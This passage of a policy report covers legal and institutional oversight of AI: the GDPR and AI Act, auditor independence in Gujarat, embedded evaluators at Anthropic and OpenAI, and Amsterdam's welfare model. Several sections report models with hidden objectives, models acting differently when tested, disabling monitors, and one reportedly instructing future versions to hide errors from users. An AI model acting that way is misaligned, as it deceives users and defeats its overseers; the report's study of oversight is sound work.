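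Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a reviewer has real influence, whereas a system with a reviewer can still be high-risk under the AI Act. This limit on Article 22 tempts organisations to appoint someone who just clicks "approve". European data protection authorities have long held that such token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

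In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed only the general method and treated the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Under that view, the customer would have had no effective protection, because the bank did not know how the score had been calculated.

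The court did not define how strongly a decision must rely on a score before the score alone counts as deciding. The benefits agency could argue that the score did not decide alone if caseworkers cancelled one investigation in six for good reasons, but a claimant whose payments had stopped could argue that it did if they approved 99% in a few seconds each. The agency would need a record of what its staff did with the scores, because an organisation chart that includes a reviewer would not be enough.

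In November 2025 the Commission proposed a change to Article 22 as part of a separate reform of EU digital law. The new text would state when such decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A lender could then automate refusals without showing that human review was impractical, but applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

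The United Kingdom has gone further in the same direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The law permits most significant automated decisions as long as people receive information and can make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. It remains stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

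Human involvement can meet the legal test for being meaningful without being effective. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would probably pass the British test easily, yet most of them did no better than chance at choosing when to override the algorithm.

The table shows which provisions reach each level of oversight.

| Level | AI Act, high-risk systems | Other rules | What stays open |
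|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Articles 9, 10 and 17 | Articles 52 to 55 of the Act, for general-purpose models | Who outside the company could halt a run |
| Case | Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR Article 22; the UK's 2025 act | How many errors a reviewer must catch |
| Operational | Articles 12, 14, 20, 26 and 72 | Incident reports for general-purpose models | How large a drop in accuracy requires a stop |
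| Societal | Article 27 | Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | What to do when the people affected object |

### Compliance in practice

Technical standards are supposed to answer some of these open questions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

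The most concrete public advice comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) came out of a pilot with companies and works through two invented systems, one that proposes how much aid a family should receive and one that proposes doses for an insulin pump.

In the aid example, the responsible official checks each proposed amount against what is known about the family's finances and circumstances. The system records both its proposal and the official's final decision. This is one of the guide's best ideas, because comparing the two records shows how often officials depart from the model and, later, whether they were right to.

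The guide also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce errors. It might suggest an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right range. Providers should make this mode available only in test environments, so that no family receives a wrong payment. Testing this way is safer than planting files among real cases, but staff who know they are being tested are probably more careful than usual.

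For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. Article 14 doesn't require this, and it is doubtful as a general rule, because reviewers can add more errors than they correct when a model is rarely wrong. The insulin example also works only because the doctor approves a dose before the patient refills the pump. If the pump adjusted its dose every five minutes, the doctor would have to approve 288 decisions a day.

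The guide ends with a list of 32 items of documentation. The provider is responsible for 20, the deployer for 11, and both for one. They include manuals for the forced-error mode and for the mechanism that stops the system. The list does not include the share of forced errors that staff caught, so an agency could complete it even if its officials noticed hardly any.

### Can anyone test for compliance?

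Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see a general dilemma in testing oversight. Checklists are simple to use but may reveal little about whether oversight works. Experiments with real overseers are more informative, but they are expensive and their results depend on the setting. It is hard to say when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A regulator would also have to decide when to repeat a test, since an update to the model or a change of staff can invalidate the earlier result.

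The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is especially hard to test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness when its real concern is the bias itself. A caseworker can get full marks in a quiz on automation bias and still accept every score the model produces. They also criticise the Act for placing this duty mainly on providers, because the bias depends heavily on working conditions, which the deployer controls. The provider of a ranking model can explain the problem in its manual, but the agency using the model decides how many files each caseworker gets.

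They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would let the requirements change with the evidence, but would also make them harder to check. A standard could also address under-reliance, since Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the professionals' main problem was overriding the models too readily.

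Testing need not take prohibitively long. Measuring one caseworker's catch rate to within about seven percentage points took 200 planted errors, or a full working week at 12 minutes per file. If the agency wants only the average catch rate across its caseworkers, it can give 25 of them eight planted errors each, along with some correct files for comparison. Reviewing the files with planted errors would take each caseworker just over an hour and a half. The average could hide a few people who catch almost nothing, so a regulator might also ask how widely the results vary.

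The AI Act arguably already provides a basis for demanding such figures. Article 9 requires providers to test whether a system meets all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 14, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. Together, these provisions could oblige a provider to specify a catch rate and a rate of mistaken overrides before it sells the system, and to show that trained users achieve them. But a provider's test can't establish how well tired caseworkers at a particular agency will perform, and Article 26 doesn't require the agency to measure this.

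## Can outside evaluators and auditors be independent?

Suppose the benefits agency voluntarily tests its caseworkers and finds that they notice only 30% of planted errors. The people who ran the test work for the agency, and their managers would prefer a better figure. The agency could hire an outside firm instead, but it would choose the firm, pay it and decide which files it may see. A firm that reports 30% might not get next year's contract. A claimants' organisation has no contract to lose, but it can't see the files.

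Auditors of machine-learning models, company accounts and factories all have some version of this problem. The best experiment on how to reduce it comes from pollution audits in an Indian state.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator, which can fine the plant or close it.

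The rules already contained several safeguards. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which was usually less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

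*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. A random half of the plants had to use randomly assigned auditors, and a central pool paid these auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit. Technicians from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the technicians'.

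A simple inequality helps to explain the design. Let $b$ be what an auditor gains by passing a plant that should fail, $q$ the chance that somebody checks, and $L$ what the auditor loses if caught. Ignoring conscience, a false report pays when

$$b > q\,L$$

Under the old system, $b$ included the plant's future business and $q$ was close to zero. If $b$ is 20,000 rupees and $q$ is 20%, honesty pays better only if the auditor's potential loss, $L$, is more than 100,000 rupees. Random assignment and central payment lower $b$, because the plant can neither dismiss the auditor nor reward a favorable report. Back-checks raise $q$, and paying auditors for accuracy raises $L$.

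Towards the end, the researchers sent the same technicians to some of the plants under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, many of them just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a reduction of about 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result does not depend on finding more honest auditors.

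The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

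### What carries over to machine learning

A back-check requires something that two people can measure, as when two technicians sample the same chimney. A second auditor could also recalculate the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits, or give the benefits agency's caseworkers another set of planted files. The Gujarat example is a fairly good guide for audits like these, and an agency's auditor could easily work for a central fund instead of the agency.

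Nobody has an instrument that measures whether one of the most capable language models would act against its developer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure test results show much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said in the same report that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one of them may have been lenient, or they may have tested different things.

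Random assignment would also be harder to apply to frontier AI, because it works best with many auditors and many plants. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can evaluate them. An evaluator that falls out with one developer loses a large share of its potential clients. Central payment would be easier to apply, since a levy on developers could fund evaluations without letting any developer set the fee.

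Another possible substitute for back-checks is to train a model to have a known flaw and see whether evaluators find it, much as an agency plants wrong scores. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams and one flaw are not much evidence, but the result suggests that an evaluator's access matters as much as the evaluator's honesty.

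### Planning for overseers who fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws on democratic theory to argue that institutions should plan for human overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives. Constitutions guard against dishonest or incompetent officials by limiting terms of office, dividing powers and letting courts review decisions, and people can trust the officials more because of these safeguards.

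He derives six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. They might apply to the benefits agency as follows, though the examples are not his. The agency would have to justify its ranking model and how it oversees that model. The auditor's appointment would expire after three years. Several people would sign each finding, and the body that sets the standards would not also judge whether the agency meets them. A claimant could challenge a finding in court, and all findings would be public.

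Gujarat's old rules show the risk of applying only one such principle. A limit on how long a firm can audit one plant does little if the plant also picks the next auditor. Gujarat had such a limit, and nearly a third of the audits still contained a false pass.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditors employed or contracted by a company from outsiders such as journalists, academics and civil-society groups. Outsiders can choose their own questions, often on behalf of the people a system affects, but the company has no reason to help them and may obstruct them. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been collecting political advertisements with a browser extension that volunteers installed.

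Raji and colleagues draw on audits in finance, health and environmental protection to argue that the law should give qualified outsiders access and protect them from retaliation. They also want a body that accredits and supervises auditors, a national incident reporting system so that auditors know where to look, and some assurance that audits have consequences. They do not expect audits to make companies accountable without such institutions.

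Companies can fairly object to open access because someone who studies a frontier model's training in detail could pass trade secrets to a competitor, or information about dangerous abilities to someone who would misuse it. Outsiders should therefore have to keep specific information confidential, as tax inspectors and bank examiners do, but the risk of leaks is a poor reason to let a company choose its examiner.

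### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to solve the access problem by agreeing to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring them in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quoted unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was for company staff to watch the embedded teams as they worked. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe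 all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms as described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length.

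| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | METR: misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring. Transluce: gaps in alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internals during training |
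| Access | Six people with offices, company computers and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Six people with selected models, checkpoints, code and training data, and staff approved by OpenAI | METR: checkpoints and records from one run. Transluce: approved models, documents and staff. Goodfire: "deep access" |
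| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | No end dates reported |
| Payment | METR's own funds, if Anthropic's plan for nonprofits applies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI removes confidential information |
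| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff said | Findings after redaction. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's scheme gives METR more freedom in what its team can look at and publish. Anthropic's staff may share information with the team's six members as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. METR cannot reveal the passages that Anthropic removes, but it can announce that it considers a removal unjustified, according to the company's post as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR also prevents colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the team's work.

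These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic requires approval only for evaluators it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models operate. It would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review, but the right to publish would matter most if this first review contained bad news.

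Apollo's task at OpenAI is more limited but fairly specific. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion (working secretly against the developer's control), that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

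Information from conversations is harder for Apollo to use. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip, but Apollo's agreed access may not include the logs needed to settle the matter.

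### Does OpenAI's scheme meet Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who doubts her manager's safety case is unlikely to tell Apollo under that rule.

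OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI also concedes, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's alignment assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had asked for private interviews with staff and for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

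Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right on the published terms, under which OpenAI chooses the assessors' colleagues and keeps the assessors off its messaging system, unlike ordinary employees. The scheme may well meet the looser promise of outside assessment that OpenAI made at the White House, which is the one OpenAI mentions in its announcement.

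A dispute over OpenAI's firing of three employees in October made the critics more suspicious. The three had worked on safety, and a spokesperson said they had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

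OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to embedding them. It then did so. Given the result, Korbak sees Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

The two accounts could describe the same conduct. An employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission has broken a rule about sensitive information and also helped the evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three employees shared and what the rules allowed. How the dismissals affect evaluations depends more on what the remaining staff believe. A short public list of what nobody may share, like Anthropic's three exclusions, would let employees know that everything else is safe to discuss.

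### Who pays

Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It has named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for that work directly, while nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

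Goodfire's ties to OpenAI also make its position there awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug training runs and improve alignment, which thezvi likens to contract work. This work may improve safety more than any of the audits, but a company that helps fix a model is poorly placed to judge whether the fix worked.

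An evaluator that refuses developers' money is still not fully independent. METR now needs the goodwill of both Anthropic and OpenAI to do its most important work, and either company can choose different evaluators next time without explaining why. In the inequality from Gujarat, $b$ therefore includes future access as well as future fees.

### Looking at training as well as the finished model

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given some of them early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, but a checkpoint only lets them test the model, without a record of how it was trained.

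Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It wants outsiders to assess the training run, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards, the model's attempts at the tasks, and what the developer did about warning signs.

Suppose a model disables its monitor in 8% of tests at an early checkpoint. The developers change the rewards, and the finished model does so in none of 1,000 tests. This makes a rate above about 0.3% unlikely in tests of that kind, but it doesn't show whether the model lost the tendency or learned to recognise tests. An evaluator who could examine the checkpoints might see that the rate fell just when the model began to write in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

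Research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know somebody is testing them. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research says that a good result on a test of whether a model resists being shut down means much less if the developer trained the model to do well on it, and that only the training data can show whether this happened.

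Training runs produce far more material than a small team can read. If a run produces 100,000 episodes a day and ten of them are seriously bad, six people who each read 100 randomly chosen episodes a day would have about a 6% daily chance of seeing a bad one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity on keeping up.

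The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. Embedded teams will have more time, but they too will depend on software to find the episodes worth reading. If the developer supplies that software, the teams will need to test it by planting some bad episodes and checking whether it finds them.

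### What public rules add

Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank has no legal right to decline its examiners, choose them or end their visit, whereas METR and Apollo may do only what they have agreed with the company concerned.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord gives four more companies a reason to give outsiders access, but each company still sets the terms, and Trump has praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

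European rules go further in places. The Digital Services Act lets large platforms choose and pay their auditors, as in Gujarat, but it bars fees that depend on the result. An auditor also may not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. Accenture would struggle to meet a similar rule at Anthropic. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to have independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. It exempts models that are about as safe as one already assessed, and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exemption is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also lets developers go without outside evaluation because of that shortage.

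In the United States, the states have acted first. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee in Korbak's position might have more protection when reporting to the attorney general than to METR.

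Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol and through which people could report auditors' misconduct. The register would raise $L$ by making it possible to exclude an auditor who files false reports, but someone would still have to repeat enough audits to catch one. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement, but it has not yet taken effect.

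Congress has considered a stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The government would choose the evaluators, and a developer that refused could not deploy. A year later, when the six companies signed the accord, no federal law required any outside evaluation of their models.

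Investigators can already compel some disclosure after something goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which can demand documents from companies, has opened an inquiry into the AI laboratories. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawyers in such a case can request internal messages and question employees under oath, which is more than any of OpenAI's four assessors can do, but they can ask about a training run only long after it has ended.

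## How should oversight be divided among the levels?

A developer monitoring the right metric could catch a fault within a second that a court may not examine until years after it did harm. The benefits agency can't check for every fault at every level, so it needs to know which faults each level can detect, how soon, and who can repair them.

### Four faults in one model

The table follows four faults through the agency's ranking model.

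| Fault | Training level | Case level | Operational level | Societal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of past claims gives the time since the last review in days instead of months | A sudden jump in the gradient | Odd scores with no visible cause | Perhaps poor results, months later | Perhaps unequal results, years later |
| The model flags a woman who moved three times to get away from a violent partner | Nothing | Her reasons for moving, in the file | One failed investigation among thousands | Nothing, unless she complains |
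| The mix of applicants slowly changes | Nothing, unless developers test on later claims | What looks like bad luck | A falling share of successful investigations | Perhaps unequal results |
| The labels come from investigators who searched one district harder | A low error | Investigations that do find overpayments | A normal success rate | Different results for people with the same score |

The corrupted batch is the quickest to find. For the claimant with a score of 0.2 and a label of 1, the gradient entry for the review weight was $-9.6$. If her record lists the time as 365 days instead of 12 months, the entry at the same score is $-0.8\times365=-292$, about thirty times as large. A monitor can stop the run at that step, and the developers can correct the data and return to the last checkpoint. If nobody is watching and clipping shortens the step, training continues with slightly wrong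 parameters, and nothing later will identify the batch as the cause.

Only a caseworker can catch the mistaken flag in time. She needs about 12 minutes to read the file, and she can cancel the investigation before the letter goes out. Retraining wouldn't help, because the model's inputs don't include the reason for the moves.

The gradual change takes much longer to detect. Suppose the share of investigations that find an overpayment falls from 30% by half a percentage point a month. With 417 investigations a month, the control chart would typically raise an alarm in about the 14th month. A chart of the average over the last six months varies less and would typically raise one in about the eighth. Drift measures on the inputs may give a warning sooner, though they can't show whether accuracy has suffered. Developers can also test for the problem before launch by using newer data. *Reducing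 SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a model that ranks US food-benefit cases for review, trains the model on records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and uses it to predict errors in 2024. Once the change is confirmed, the modelling team has to retrain the model on recent labels.

Detecting the bad label requires an audit. Suppose the agency takes 400 claims from the over-searched district and 400 from elsewhere, all with similar high scores, and investigates them with equal care. If 20% of the claims from the district and 30% of the others contain an overpayment, the difference is more than three standard errors. Those 800 investigations would take the agency's staff about two months, but nobody is likely to order them unless they already suspect a problem. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*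 that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. An agency can at least test for it by reinvestigating past claims without consequences for the claimants.

The people who see the gradual change and the bad label can't repair them. The analysts don't train the model, and the auditors can't make the agency pay for better labels. The agency therefore has to give both groups the right to get a decision, by a fixed date, from someone who can order the repair.

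### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few researchers have independently evaluated public-sector AI in use. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model very similar to the benefits agency's, is an exception because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

Amsterdam began designing the Smart Check model in 2019. Caseworkers already screened every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The model was supposed to take over the screening and send investigators fewer people, with better grounds for suspicion. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to protect people from debt, since anyone who receives too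 much has to pay it back. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is MIT Technology Review's part of a joint investigation with Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two problems with the labels. Whether an application was "investigation-worthy" was a subjective judgment by staff, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in normal screening.

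The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte were among those who approved the project. But after several meetings, the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. More safeguards might not have persuaded the council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in such systems only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of them.

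In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

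The bottom row is the product of the two above it. A non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the bottom row so that needless investigations would fall evenly on the two groups. If the model still flags one group more often, its flags on the other group must then be wrong more often. No adjustment can avoid this, and choosing which row to equalise is a political decision.

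Applicants with a non-Western nationality did worst and were nearly twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants' cases that had deserved investigation and less to those that hadn't, and did the opposite for non-Western applicants. This nearly removed the difference, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

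In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, but only for advice. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third made the decision. The staff also had training and instructions against automation bias.

Accounts of the results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but were about as likely to be justified as under the old method. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to the city's account in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

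Neither comparison with the old method is very strong. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, though MIT Technology Review reports that a person also reviewed them. The city's caution about bias seems reasonable. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a difference of only 1.4 standard errors. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 2.1. The apparent reversal could therefore be partly due to chance, but a pilot of this size could not show that the model was fair either.

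Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, though people had placed hopes in the model partly because the caseworkers were themselves biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. Stopping a model is also a decision to use whatever replaces it, and the city had good evidence that the caseworkers' decisions were unfair too.

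Testing before launch revealed one bias and the pilot revealed signs of another, so both were worth doing. But the Participation Council had objected 20 months before the alderman stopped the project, and its argument about proportionality did not depend on pilot data. City councillors could have settled that question early, but they learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council, saying that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly and promising a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

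### The childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of a national scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which benefit claims officials should check by hand. The model was trained on earlier claims, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why a score was high.

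Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center article. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives more than 20,000 families. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned in January 2021.

A high score by itself led only to a check. Much of the harm came from what officials did next under a very strict reading of the law. If a family received €10,000 for childcare in a year and could not prove that it had paid €200 of its own share, the tax administration could demand back the whole €10,000. Parents who officials decided had acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan. Investigators also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, a step that required no risk score. The highest administrative court accepted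 the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, and a parliamentary committee later criticised ministers, parliament and judges.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that an algorithm "played a leading role". That is a fair account of how families came under suspicion, but the repayment rule would have ruined families however they were selected, and only a court or parliament could fix that rule. A perfect reviewer could have cleared parents who had made no mistake, but she would have confirmed that the flag on the family with the missing €200 was correct.

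The government's later plans deal mainly with the models. A letter published in the Dutch state's Officiële bekendmakingen calls for tests beforehand, repeated checks for bias and proportionality, and oversight before, during and after use. These measures would probably have exposed the use of nationality, but they would have helped with the repayment rule only if "proportionality" covered what happens to people after they are flagged.

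### Choosing a level

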